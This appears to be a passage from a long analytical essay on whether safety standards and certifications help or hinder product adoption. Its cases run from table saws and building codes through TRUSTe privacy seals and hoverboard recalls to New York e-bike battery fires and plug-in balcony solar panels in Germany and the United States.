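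Under new leadership, the CPSC announced in August 2025 that it would drop the rule. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said in the CPSC announcement that the agency would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". A German company, TTS, had bought SawStop. The formal withdrawal appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 September, and the commission would have to publish a new proposal to try again. The National Consumers League, in *CPSC Abandons Critical Safety Rulemakings, Leaving Consumers at Risk*, called the withdrawal political and said the commission had chosen more amputations.

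For two decades buyers could choose saws with or without skin detection, so the dispute helps test whether buyers will pay for safety. The consumer league estimates that blade injuries cost society more than $4 billion a year, or roughly $73,000 each. The commission counted 559 injuries a year for every 100,000 bench saws, the small portable type. Together these figures imply that injuries cost about $400 a year for each bench saw, or $4,000 over its ten-year life. The commission expected skin detection to add between $285 and $700 to the price. On these averages the device adds far less to the price than the injuries cost, yet many buyers kept choosing saws without it.

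Some of those buyers rarely use their saws or believe they are careful enough. The $73,000 probably also includes pain and lost quality of life, which buyers may value less than economists do. Fear of injury was not stopping people from buying table saws. Companies shipped between 746,000 and 995,000 a year to the American market from 2018 to 2020, compared with 429,000 to 825,000 from 2002 to 2017. A mandate would have spread the safety device faster but probably reduced the number of new saws sold.

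### Building codes and four ways to save money

Individual disputes cannot show how much codes slow new methods in general. *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation* (Sharon Oster and John Quigley, 1977) examined this more systematically by studying which American localities allowed four cheaper ways of building houses: electrical cable with a nonmetallic covering, factory-assembled plumbing, and both thinner studs and wider gaps between studs in interior walls that support no weight.

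One study found that whether a town permitted a building product depended partly on local circumstances, such as the education of the chief building official, the strength of construction unions and the size of local building firms. An interior wall that carries no load needs about the same strength in one town as in the next, so safety alone was unlikely to explain why one town allowed thinner studs and another did not.

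This study is better evidence than a lawsuit that codes can delay useful products, because it covers many places and does not depend on a manufacturer's complaint. But it measures whether the local code allowed a method, not how many builders used it. Builders might not have wanted thinner studs, whether or not their town allowed them. The study also concerns decisions by local governments, many of which started from private model codes but then changed them, so private committees were responsible for only part of the delay.

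The four methods mostly made houses cheaper to build. Delaying them would have raised costs a little and might have led to slightly fewer new houses, but people kept building homes without them. This is similar to the disputes over the burner and the conduit, where exclusion affected which version of a product people used much more than whether they used one at all.

### Rejections with good reasons

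Committees and laboratories also rightly reject many products. Many that failed Underwriters Laboratories' early tests, for instance, must have been dangerous. A maker whose product fails has an incentive to blame competitors, and may sincerely believe the complaint.

*Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988) is the best-known case that a standards body won. Consolidated made sucker rods, the long steel rods that drive the pump at the bottom of an oil well. Judge Wisdom of the federal appeals court writes that Consolidated accused the institute, the oil industry's trade association, of delaying certification of its equipment and so keeping it out of the market. Judge Parker, who handled an earlier stage, names three companies that Consolidated accused of conspiring with the institute.

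The appeals court ruled for the institute because oil producers could still buy uncertified rods and the institute had not pressed anyone to refuse them. Under the ruling, a slow or mistaken opinion about a product does not by itself violate antitrust law, though this doesn't establish that the institute was right to take so long. Radiant Burners' allegation was more serious because the utilities on the committee also controlled the gas.

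Ross Cheit's *Setting Safety Standards* (1990) compares private and government standards for the same hazards in four areas: grain elevators, wood stoves, gas heaters and aviation fire safety. Cheit found that neither kind was consistently stricter, and that private committees were not simply tools of industry. The committees often had better technical information and revised their standards more regularly, while regulators tended to act after disasters. Four pairs of standards are a small sample, but they are a fairer test than lawsuits because Cheit did not select for disputes.

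The table saw dispute partly fits this pattern. UL revised its standard repeatedly while the commission went 22 years without issuing a rule, but none of the revisions required the device that would have cost saw makers the most.

Lawsuits are a biased sample. Only makers who believe a committee has wronged them sue, so a list of famous cases makes committees look worse than they are. ASME was answering between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about its boiler code, according to the Hydrolevel dissent, and hardly any led to a scandal. Lawsuits also miss some of the harm, because a maker can sue only if it survives long enough, can afford lawyers and finds out what happened. Hydrolevel might never have learned who wrote the letter if James had not testified. Inventors who gave up after a vague refusal, or never applied because they expected one, left no court record.

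### Keeping competitors from controlling the vote

Since these decisions, American standards bodies have had to take antitrust law seriously. Companies can agree on a safety standard, but courts look much harder at joint efforts to enforce it, such as refusing to supply gas for unapproved appliances. In 2004, Congress let standards bodies that register with the government pay actual damages instead of triple, but it did not extend this protection to companies that take part in their committees.

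Lawsuits came too late to help Hydrolevel, so procedures that prevent exclusion matter more. One common safeguard is to balance the votes. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies, tells safety committees not to let any single interest group hold more than a third of the seats. That limit alone would not have kept plastic conduit from being shut out, because the 230 recruits cast at most 29% of the votes at the meeting. A waiting period would have worked better, and the fire protection association now lets people vote at its meetings only if they have been members for at least 180 days.

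Appeals can help if the people who hear them are independent and consider more than whether someone broke a rule. Indian Head's appeal failed because the directors asked only whether the steel companies had broken one. ASME's investigators failed because they did not find out who had written the original question. A committee could avoid this by making members declare their employers' interests and barring them from deciding questions about competitors' products.

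Appeals also give power to whoever hears them. In a later dispute over the electrical code, described in EC&M's *NEC survives ANSI appeal*, an appellant named Bravin complained that the association's directors had ignored his argument about what counts as consensus. Cote, defending the association, replied that it needed full authority over appeals to police its committees as antitrust law required.

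Committees can also write performance tests instead of naming materials or designs. A limit on toxic smoke would apply equally to steel and plastic conduit, and makers could try to meet it with a better plastic. The commission's table saw proposal took this approach, so SawStop's brake, Bosch's explosive charge and Felder's magnets could all qualify if they kept the cut shallow enough.

The details of a performance test can still favor one design. Bosch and the Power Tool Institute complained that the commission's square probe might touch less of the blade than a round finger would, so a saw would react later and cut deeper. The commission replied that its tests had produced shallow cuts anyway and that makers could use a round probe. Changing the probe would not have helped Bosch with the patents. A private committee may have an advantage over the commission on patents, because ANSI's rules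 ask companies to license patents essential to a standard on reasonable terms.

Most of these safeguards take time, and delay can seriously hurt a small company with one product. If a full committee had to debate every question about the boiler code, newcomers might wait years for an answer, and Consolidated had complained about such delays. After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME adopted a quicker remedy by publishing every written question about its codes with its reply, so that a company could see what ASME was telling the company's customers. In a few cases, ASME found technical mistakes while reviewing the replies for publication, and it printed corrections.

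## Website privacy seals: a mark that attracted the wrong firms

While standards committees sometimes kept sound products off the market, the organizations that certified websites' privacy practices in the late 1990s accepted companies that the certifiers' founders might have wanted to keep out.

Distrust was also much more common among internet users than it had been among buyers of boilers or electric irons. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), a report for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cites a survey in which 87% of experienced internet users were somewhat or very concerned about their privacy online. Only about a quarter of users had bought anything online. If a safety mark could release demand held back by distrust, online shopping was a good place for it to do so.

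### What the seals promised

TRUSTe, the first privacy seal program, opened in June 1997 as a nonprofit. Its founders were CommerceNet, an industry consortium, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. BBBOnline, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, followed in March 1999. Both charged approved companies an annual fee, which rose with revenue, to display a logo on their websites. BBBOnline's fee ranged from $150 to $3,000 in 1999, and TRUSTe's ranged from $500 to $25,000 by 2008 (Connolly 2008, *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy*).

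TRUSTe planned three logos, for good, acceptable and bad privacy policies. No company wanted to display the bad one, so TRUSTe switched to a single logo. At first, this logo meant little more than that a site had a privacy policy and was not known to have broken it. From December 1998, TRUSTe's license also set standards for telling visitors how a site used their data, giving them choices about it, letting them see it and keeping it secure. TRUSTe checked privacy statements for changes and planted traceable entries in companies' databases to see whether the companies honored removal requests. It could send in outside auditors if it suspected a violation.

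BBBOnline required more of applicants for its seal. They had to answer a detailed questionnaire and belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which meant having a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

Visitors had almost no way to tell whether a company kept its promises. Someone who typed an email address into a form might receive junk mail from a stranger weeks later, without knowing which of a dozen websites had sold the address. Clicking on TRUSTe's logo led to a page confirming that the seal was genuine, but the page did not show what the company did with visitors' data.

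The seals also covered less than many visitors probably assumed. In 1999 AOL, the internet provider, gave members' details to telemarketers. AOL and TRUSTe said that the seal applied to aol.com but not to members.aol.com, where people went once they had joined. In a 2003 experiment that Connolly describes, only 42% of participants recognized TRUSTe's seal and 29% recognized BBBOnline's, while 15% recognized a fake seal that the researchers had made from clip art.

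### Certified sites against half a million others

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used automated website tests by a company called SiteAdvisor to observe some of what visitors could not. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware, software that secretly monitors its user. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

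Edelman took about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by an internet provider, and compared SiteAdvisor's ratings with the two programs' membership lists from around January 2006.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnline | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
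| Not certified by BBBOnline | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman shows with Bayes' rule that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

A privacy seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In these data, TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less for having the seal.

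The gap is partly due to the kinds of sites compared. A simple page with no forms or downloads cannot send spam or install spyware, and many uncertified sites were presumably of this kind. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's members still did worse, but by less. Judging from the coefficients, roughly 7% of them were untrustworthy, compared with 5% of similar uncertified sites, so the risk was about one and a half times as high rather than double.

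BBBOnline's better record is less certain. At the average rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, and three were. That difference is not statistically significant and could be luck.

SiteAdvisor's tests also measured something different from what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of messages a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, as long as it followed its own policy. Edelman argues that users cared about spam and spyware regardless of the rules, which seems right, but an untrustworthy site was not necessarily violating its license. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

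TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy, while its own program would err toward calling them trustworthy. It also said that one of the worst sites Edelman named, which installed a toolbar in users' browsers, had appeared on its membership list by mistake. Connolly counts more than a dozen such claims. Even if twelve of the 50 untrustworthy sites had never held a seal, 4.2% of the remaining certified sites would be untrustworthy, still well above 2.5%.

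TRUSTe's membership seems to have become worse over time. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of the 28 sites on its January 1998 list was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers all 1,554 members, including those outside the most visited sites. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and had to assume that sites had not changed. The count probably also missed dishonest sites that had already closed, so the early lists may look cleaner than they were.

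An FTC survey from early 2000 offers some evidence that the seals once meant more. *Privacy Online* (2000) reports that 52% of the sealed sites in a random sample of busy sites at least partly addressed all four of the FTC's privacy principles, compared with 20% of all the sites that collected personal information. But the survey examined only what sites promised, and a dishonest company can easily copy a good privacy policy.

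### Why an easy test appeals to bad companies

A seal is worth most to a company that visitors don't already trust. Suppose two sites each have 100,000 visitors a year and earn $2 per registration. One is a well-known shop where 10,000 people register, and a seal would bring in another 100, worth $200. The other is an unknown site that sells its users' email addresses. Only 2,000 people register there, but a seal would bring in another 1,000, worth $2,000. If the seal costs $500 and anyone can get it, only the unknown site would profit from buying one.

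A strict certifier would change this. Suppose $1.50 of the $2 the unknown site earns per registration comes from selling addresses, and the certifier forbids such sales and catches anyone who breaks the rule. With the seal, the site would have 3,000 registrations worth 50 cents each, or $1,500, compared with the $4,000 it earns without one, so it would not seek the seal. The seal would then be worth most to honest but unknown companies.

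Some of TRUSTe's customers were of that kind. A manager at BrainPlay.com, a small online shop that had both seals, told Entrepreneur's *For Your Eyes Only* that the logos let customers know "we're not just a fly-by-night organization". But fly-by-night organizations could get TRUSTe's logo too. Edelman gave a test email address to one member, Maxmoolah, which offered "free" gifts, and the address then received 485 messages a week.

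The example does not explain why Microsoft and eBay, which were already well known, also displayed the seal. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's founding companies wanted private certification as an alternative to FTC regulation. Having such famous members would also have made the seal more valuable to the dubious companies that joined later.

TRUSTe still had about 2,400 members in 2008, two years after Edelman first presented the findings. In theory, visitors should eventually learn that a seal means nothing, and companies should stop paying for it. Edelman suggests this may not happen, because people may judge a seal by the sites that held it years ago, or because enough of them may never learn.

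### A certifier with little to lose

TRUSTe earned a fee only when it approved a site. Underwriters Laboratories also relied on manufacturers' fees, but it charged for failed tests too, and fire insurers controlled its board. TRUSTe's board at various times included directors from Microsoft, AOL and RealNetworks, all of which TRUSTe certified. According to Connolly, TRUSTe's chief executive said that companies would not join if they needed each user's consent for every use of personal data.

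TRUSTe rarely punished its members, and told critics that its goal was fixing problems, not "kicking out websites". Between January 2003 and the time of Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change its practices or its privacy statement. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet, which offered free iPods to people who tried other companies' products, and found no violation. New York's attorney general later accused Gratis of selling the details of 7.2 million people. TRUSTe did expel the company in February 2005.

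A boiler insurer such as Hartford had to pay for its mistakes. TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnline also disclaimed liability, so both risked little except their reputations. If TRUSTe had promised $10 to everyone whose details a certified company sold, it would have owed $72 million for Gratis alone. Its reported revenue in 2008 was $5 million. Compensation on Hartford's model would also have been difficult to arrange, because it is hard to trace a leaked address or put a price on the harm.

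BBBOnline also charged its members fees, but it was less lenient than TRUSTe. Edelman attributes this to its tradition of self-regulation and to its local bureaus, which were close enough to applicants to know something about them. But its reviews were slow, and it had a backlog of applicants. BBBOnline stopped taking new members in 2007 and closed the privacy program in July 2008, when it had about 700 members. TRUSTe became a for-profit company the same month.

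The FTC eventually took action against TRUSTe over its reviews. TRUSTe had told the public that it recertified every company each year, but according to the FTC's *Complaint*, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of recertifying companies whose websites still called TRUSTe a nonprofit, in some cases until the fall of 2013.

TRUSTe agreed in November 2014 to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its reviews. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final the following March, states that TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the charges. TRUSTe (2014) said it had missed less than 10% of its scheduled reviews, all for customers with multi-year contracts. Its chief executive added that it had reviewed "the vast majority" of these customers every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste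 deceived consumers* (2014).

The FTC did not allege that the companies TRUSTe had failed to review were mistreating their users, so the case is better evidence about TRUSTe than about its members. The penalty was small, at less than $200 per missed review, while TRUSTe's cheapest seal had cost $500 a year in 2008. Visitors could not have noticed the missing reviews, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done them.

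### Whether seals helped online shopping

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether seals change what people do. *The Value of Privacy Assurance* (Hui, Teo and Lee, 2007) reports a field experiment in which a privacy statement and an offer of money each led more people to disclose personal information, but a privacy seal did not. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* describes a randomized experiment covering 9,098 shopping sessions at one online retailer, where showing a seal made visitors more likely to buy. A large seal provider with an interest in the result ran that experiment, though random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss.

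Both results could be correct. A shopper about to pay an unfamiliar retailer may worry about whether the goods will arrive, which is a separate concern from what happens to their email address. But, as with Volvo's seat belts, some of the extra customers would otherwise have bought from a competitor.

Surveys from the time suggest that distrust reduced retailers' sales. The FTC cited an estimate that privacy concerns led to up to $2.8 billion in lost sales in 1999, when online retail sales totaled between $20 billion and $33 billion. That would be a loss of 8 to 14% of actual sales, but the estimate depends on people correctly predicting what they would have bought if they had been less worried.

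Online sales rose anyway, from about $3 billion in 1997 to $9 billion in 1998. TRUSTe had only 28 certified sites at the start of 1998 and 319 a year later. In early 2000, 8% of the FTC's random sample of busy sites displayed a privacy seal. But 45% of the very busiest sites had one, so the seals may have reassured some early shoppers. By 2008, only seven of the world's 50 most visited sites had a seal of any kind. Online shopping kept growing after BBBOnline's privacy seal disappeared, and Americans spent about $300 billion online in 2014, the year of the FTC's case against TRUSTe.

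Shoppers had protections other than seals. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for a thief's purchases to $50, and a buyer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrive. The bank or the retailer then bears the loss, so both have a reason to prevent fraud. This arrangement is closer to Hartford's than TRUSTe's was, and a shopper doesn't have to judge whether the website is honest. Retailers could also offer refunds, and eBay let buyers rate sellers publicly before TRUSTe existed.

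Another common fear was that card numbers would be stolen on their way to the retailer, which encryption addressed by scrambling them. TRUSTe required encryption for sensitive data, but Edelman points out that the card networks' rules already did. An FTC advisory committee thought the greater danger came after the data arrived, when a thief could steal thousands of card numbers at once from a retailer's computers. Encryption in transit may therefore have increased shoppers' confidence more than their safety.

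It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, because internet access and the range of goods for sale were growing at the same time. Card protections probably mattered more than privacy seals, since they covered purchases whether or not the shop was certified. But card protections did not stop retailers from selling customers' details, which was the danger the seals were supposed to address. In one survey from around 2000, 92% of people in online households said they did not trust online companies to keep their information confidential, though many of them evidently shopped online anyway.

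The seals may have had more influence on regulators. In July 1999 the FTC called them an encouraging development and advised Congress against a general online privacy law for the time being. In May 2000 it voted three to two to ask for such a law, warning that online commerce would not reach its full potential without one. Congress did not pass one, and online commerce grew enormously. If a law would have slowed that growth, the seals may have helped by delaying the FTC's request, much as Manchester's boiler inspectors helped to hold off compulsory inspection. But a year's delay is unlikely to have made much difference.

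## Hoverboards, electric bicycles and plug-in solar panels

Over the past decade, safety standards came at very different stages in the adoption of three electrical products. UL wrote a standard for hoverboards, the two-wheeled boards that a rider steers by leaning, after Americans had bought hundreds of thousands of them. New York City began requiring certification for electric bicycles after their batteries had caused several hundred fires. US states required certification for solar panels that plug into an ordinary socket when no maker could yet get it.

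A late safety standard leaves dangerous products in people's homes, while an early one can keep a useful product off the market until engineers have worked out the tests. A standard introduced at the peak of a craze or the start of a boom can also seem to have caused the fall or rise in sales that followed.

### Half a million hoverboards

Hoverboards sold fast in the second half of 2015 without any safety mark, and some of their lithium-ion batteries soon caught fire. In December the largest US airlines banned the boards from their planes, and Amazon and other retailers stopped selling some or all models. Early in 2016 UL published UL 2272, a set of requirements for the boards' electrical systems. On 18 February the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told makers, importers and retailers to meet the standard and said it would treat boards that didn't comply as defective. The standard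 was still voluntary in name, but a company that ignored it risked a recall.

The 6 July recall covered about 501,000 boards, according to CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). ABC11's *CPSC recalling more than 500,000 hoverboards due to fire hazard* (2016) reported that stores had sold them between June 2015 and May 2016 and that the agency knew of at least 99 incidents. The law firm Wilson Elser (2016) noted that the recall covered nearly every major brand then on sale. CPSC also told owners to stop using any board without UL 2272 certification, according to News On 6 (2016).

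Reported incidents came to about one per 5,000 recalled boards in less than a year of use. American factory owners in the 1880s accepted a risk of boiler explosion about nine times as high. But factories needed steam, while families could easily do without hoverboards. Airlines, retailers and others who could block hoverboards also had little to lose by doing so.

Fear of fire had not held back the original hoverboard boom, so in 2015 there were no waiting buyers for a safety standard to reassure. The strongest argument that the standard helped adoption is that it gave shops a way to decide which boards to restock. The makers evidently thought a certificate would help. Swagway, whose 267,000 boards made up more than half of the recall, offered owners a repair or a credit toward one of its UL 2272 certified models, according to CPSC's *Swagway Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards* (2016).

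Sales after July 2016 could not settle the question on their own. They could have fallen because buyers still distrusted hoverboards or because children had moved on to another toy, and they could have recovered because the certificate had reassured parents or only because retailers had restocked. The most useful evidence would be prices from the few months of 2016 when shops sold certified and uncertified boards side by side. If distrust was holding back sales, certified boards should have sold for noticeably more than similar uncertified ones, whereas both kinds should have been piling up in warehouses if the craze was over.

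The recall did not remove every dangerous board either. Hoverboard LLC recalled about 70,000 boards but later went out of business, and CPSC's *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) now carries a notice that owners can no longer get a remedy. Fires also continued after the craze ended. In March 2023 another company, Jetson, recalled about 53,000 hoverboards of one model after a house fire in Pennsylvania killed two girls.

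### Battery fires in New York

Thousands of people in New York use electric bicycles for work, delivering restaurant meals. The table covers fires from the batteries of e-bikes, scooters and similar devices. It combines fire department figures reported by the local news outlet THE CITY (2022), Fox News' *New York City firefighters battle five-alarm fire started by e-bike battery*, FOX 5 NY's *FDNY once again sounds alarm on lithium-ion battery fires in NYC* (2024) and FireRescue1 (2026).

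| Year | Fires | Deaths | Deaths per 100 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 104 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2022 | 220 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 | 6.7 |
| 2024 | at least 171 | 6 | at most 3.5 |
| 2025 | | 1 | |

In March 2023 the city passed a law banning the sale, lease or rental of e-bikes, scooters and their batteries unless a laboratory had certified them to UL's standards. The law took effect that September and did not apply to machines people already owned.

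The fire department enforced the law mainly by inspecting shops. In 2024 it inspected 585 shops, 25% more than the year before, and issued 426 summonses, 138 violation orders and 32 criminal summonses, according to Peteley, a reporter for the *Staten Island Advance*. These penalties did not always prevent fires. The department acknowledged that a battery started a fire in December 2024 in a Manhattan bike shop that inspectors had visited several times, issuing violations and summonses each time (FDNY 2024).

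Deaths fell by two thirds in 2024, and only one person died in 2025. FDNY (2025) credited its prevention, education and outreach work. Certified equipment probably helped too, but the fall came too early for it to be the main cause. Suppose a battery lasts four years and every one sold after September 2023 was safe. By the middle of 2024, riders would have replaced only about a fifth of the old batteries, so deaths would have fallen by about a fifth if nothing else had changed.

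The year 2023 was also unusually deadly. A single fire in a crowded house can kill several people, so the number of deaths varies widely from year to year. Six people died in 2024, the same number as in 2022, before the law. The number of fires is a steadier measure, and it did not fall nearly as much as deaths. The city had already had 171 fires, 64% of the previous year's total, when FOX 5 NY published its report partway through 2024.

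These figures suggest that New Yorkers became better at surviving battery fires before the number of fires fell much. The department spent $1 million on advertising and urged people to charge batteries outdoors, never overnight and never in front of an exit. A fatal fire in June 2026 shows why the advice about exits matters. A tenant in a Queens basement had left the e-bike outside but brought its battery in to charge. The fire trapped a 48-year-old man, who had to escape through a bedroom window and later died in hospital. FDNY (2026) called his death the first of the year from a battery fire that happened in 2026. Either using a certified battery or charging the old one outdoors might have prevented that fire.

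### Delivery riders and their spare batteries

E-bikes had already multiplied on New York's streets while fires rose from 30 to 268 a year, so distrust was not keeping riders away. Most riders needed a bike to earn a living. The fires also endangered many people who had no say in the purchase. THE CITY reported that 120 of the 204 battery fires in the first nine months of 2023 were in apartment buildings or private houses.

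The fire department counts fires and shop inspections rather than sales, so it is unclear whether the law led riders to buy fewer bikes or more expensive ones. More than a year after the law took effect, FireRescue1 (2025) reported that many delivery workers bought knockoff spare batteries to keep their bikes running all day. They seem to have kept riding while avoiding part of the cost of certified equipment. If so, the law has reduced adoption and improved safety by less than its opponents and supporters might expect.

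A ban on sales removes uncertified batteries only as riders replace them, so old ones will remain in use for some time. Riders who find certified batteries expensive have a reason to keep their old ones longer. A trade-in program could speed up the change by paying riders to hand over the batteries most likely to burn. Certification might be most useful for reassuring landlords, since a landlord who trusts certified e-bikes has less reason to ban all e-bikes from the building.

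### Germany's balcony panels

Small solar systems that plug into the wall are popular in Germany. One or two panels typically hang from a balcony railing, and a microinverter converts their direct current into the alternating current that household appliances use. The electricity goes first to other devices on the same circuit and then to the rest of the home (Davis, Brooks and Grber, 2026, *Safety of Plug-in Solar*), so the family buys less from the grid. The system needs no roof or electrician, so the family can take it along when they move.

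Enthusiasts used plug-in solar panels before any official rule allowed for them. In 2017 VDE, a German association that writes electrical standards and certifies products, issued the first guideline allowing for their use. In *Why Balcony Solar Panels Haven't Taken Off in the US*, Hu (2025) writes that the guideline let manufacturers sell widely and created a booming industry.

The boom took a long time to arrive, though. The table's year-end totals for 2022 to 2024 come from Wolfenstein's *Balcony solar up to 7,000 watts*. Its new registrations come from the federal energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in *Growth in renewable energy in 2024* (2025) and *Growth in renewable energy in 2025* (2026). The latest total comes from *Mindestens so viele Steckersolargeräte wie Motorräder in Deutschland* (2026), by the advocacy group balkon.solar.

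| Period | New registrations | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| To 2022 | | 74,000 |
| 2023 | 275,000 | 349,000 |
| 2024 | 435,000 | 786,000 |
| 2025 | 430,000 | about 1,216,000 |
| January to July 2026 | about 230,000 | 1,446,000 |

Five years after the guideline, Germans had registered only 74,000 systems, but they then registered almost four times as many in 2023 alone. Electricity had become expensive after Russia cut its gas supplies, cities such as Berlin and Munich were offering subsidies, and the government removed sales tax from small solar systems in January 2023. The guideline may have been necessary for the boom, but other factors evidently triggered it.

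The government simplified the rules after sales had taken off. In April 2024 it cut the registration form from about 20 entries to five, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany simplifies registration of balcony photovoltaic units*. Under a law that took effect in May, owners no longer had to register with the local grid operator or wait for a new meter. The law also raised the limit on what a system could feed into the home from 600 to 800 watts, according to heise online's *Tenant electricity and balcony power plants*. New registrations rose by 58% that year and then leveled off.

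Some of the 58% may come from more owners registering because the form became shorter. According to balkon.solar, surveys find that only a quarter to a third of owners have registered their systems, which puts the true total between 4.2 million and 5.6 million. If the share of new owners who registered rose from a quarter to a third, new registrations would grow by a third even if sales did not change. The simpler rules probably increased sales too, but by less than the increase in registrations.

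Germany had no safety standard for a complete plug-in system during this growth. VDE's standards body finished one in December 2025, after eight years of work and more than 1,250 objections, according to VDE's *DKE publishes world's first product standard for plug-in solar devices* (2025). By then Germans had registered about 1.2 million systems. They had relied on limits on power, rules for connecting to the grid and, presumably, their neighbors' good experience with the systems.

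The chief executive of VDE, which sells certification, said compliant devices would "significantly increase confidence" in the technology. Early figures do not yet support this. Germans registered about 33,000 systems a month in the first seven months of 2026, slightly fewer than the 36,000 a month in 2025. These figures are weak evidence against the claim, because VDE (2026) was still carrying out its first tests to the new standard in late January, and few certified kits can have reached shops by summer.

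The new standard may help more by relaxing the earlier requirement for a special connector. It accepts an ordinary household plug if the system has extra shock protection and no more than 960 watts of panels.

### Utah's law without a product

Hu reported that the United States had essentially no market for balcony solar in May 2025. The usual rules required owners to sign an agreement with their electric company, as if they were covering a whole roof with panels. Together with permits and other paperwork, such agreements can nearly double the price of going solar.

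In March 2025, Utah's legislature voted unanimously to exempt plug-in systems of up to 1,200 watts from the agreements. But the law covered only systems that a recognized laboratory had certified and that met the National Electrical Code. No laboratory had certified one, because no suitable standard existed, so people in Utah still couldn't use the exemption.

Manufacturers had been trying to get a standard for some time. GismoPower, a startup that makes a solar carport on wheels, won a federal grant in 2023 to develop a standard with UL. Any standard had to fit the electrical code, which did not provide for plugging a power source into a household socket. The startup and its partners proposed changes to the code, but the code's committee rejected all of them in October 2024. An official of the fire protection association that publishes the code said the code first needed a compatible ground-fault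 outlet, the kind that cuts the power when current leaks through a person. The standard and the product therefore had to wait for a new kind of outlet.

The committee had better grounds for caution than the steel makers had for their campaign against plastic conduit. A circuit breaker cuts the power when too much current flows through it, but current from a solar panel enters the circuit beyond the breaker. American sockets supply 120 volts, often on a circuit with a 15-amp breaker. A 1,200-watt system adds 10 amps, so part of the wire could carry 25 amps before the breaker trips. German sockets supply 230 volts, so an 800-watt system adds only 3.5 amps, usually to a 16-amp circuit. A company founder who promotes balcony solar in Germany told Hu that overloaded wires had not harmed anyone, but Germany's experience offers little reassurance about American homes with old wiring.

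Another worry was electric shock from the plug. A toaster's metal prongs are dead once it is unplugged, but panels in sunlight can keep producing electricity. Ken Boyce, an engineer and vice president at UL Solutions, which now runs UL's testing business, raised this risk in OPB's *Easy-to-use solar panels are coming, but utilities are trying to delay them* (2026). Electric companies objected mainly that panels might keep feeding the grid during a power cut and injure repair crews. German rules address both dangers by requiring the microinverter to shut down at once.

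UL then quickly wrote UL 3700, which covers overloaded circuits, shocks from the plug and ground-fault protection, and began testing products in January 2026. Makers can choose how to solve each problem. Even so, no complete system had passed by about April, according to *What to know before you get balcony solar*. In July, Hoymiles launched the first American microinverter certified to the standard, according to Electrek's *The US's first UL 3700 balcony solar microinverter is here* (2026). That was about sixteen months after Utah passed its law, and an inverter is only one part of a system.

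### Ten states and few certified kits

Other states passed laws before products were available. Eight had signed laws by July 2026, and California became the tenth by early October, according to Dent's *Balcony solar installations are now legal in America's most populous state* (2026). *Ensuring safety of plug-in solar* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that most of these laws limit systems to 1,200 watts and require UL 3700 certification.

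Products remained scarce in the autumn. Third Act's *What is Plug-in Solar, and When Can We Use It?*, written by volunteers who support the technology, advised people to wait for manufacturers to bring compliant systems to market. Solar United Neighbors' *Plug-in solar consumer guide* called plug-in solar "not yet widely available" and blamed permits and utility approval. One of the two groups that wrote it sells kits at cost. Its explanation fits the 40 states without laws like Utah's, but Utah's legislature had already dealt with utility approval, so the missing certificate was clearly an obstacle there after March 2025.

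Utah is therefore the clearest case in this history of a missing standard keeping a product off the market, but it is weaker evidence of how many people would have bought one. If Utah's 3.5 million people had registered systems at Germany's 2025 rate, they would have added about 18,000 in a year. That estimate is probably too high, since electricity is much cheaper in Utah and German sales stayed low for five years after VDE's first guideline. A few companies sold uncertified systems in the United States, but without sales figures it is hard to tell how strong demand was.

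The case also only partly supports the idea that certification speeds adoption by creating trust. Hu suggests that some shoppers might be wary of a system without UL's approval, which is plausible for something that feeds electricity into a home's wiring. But the people who most clearly needed reassurance were legislators, who made certification a condition of sale and use. As with the boiler code, one effect of the new standard was to remove a barrier that safety rules had created. Utah could instead have allowed uncertified systems up to a low power limit, much as Germany did, and people could have bought them in 2025 at some extra risk.

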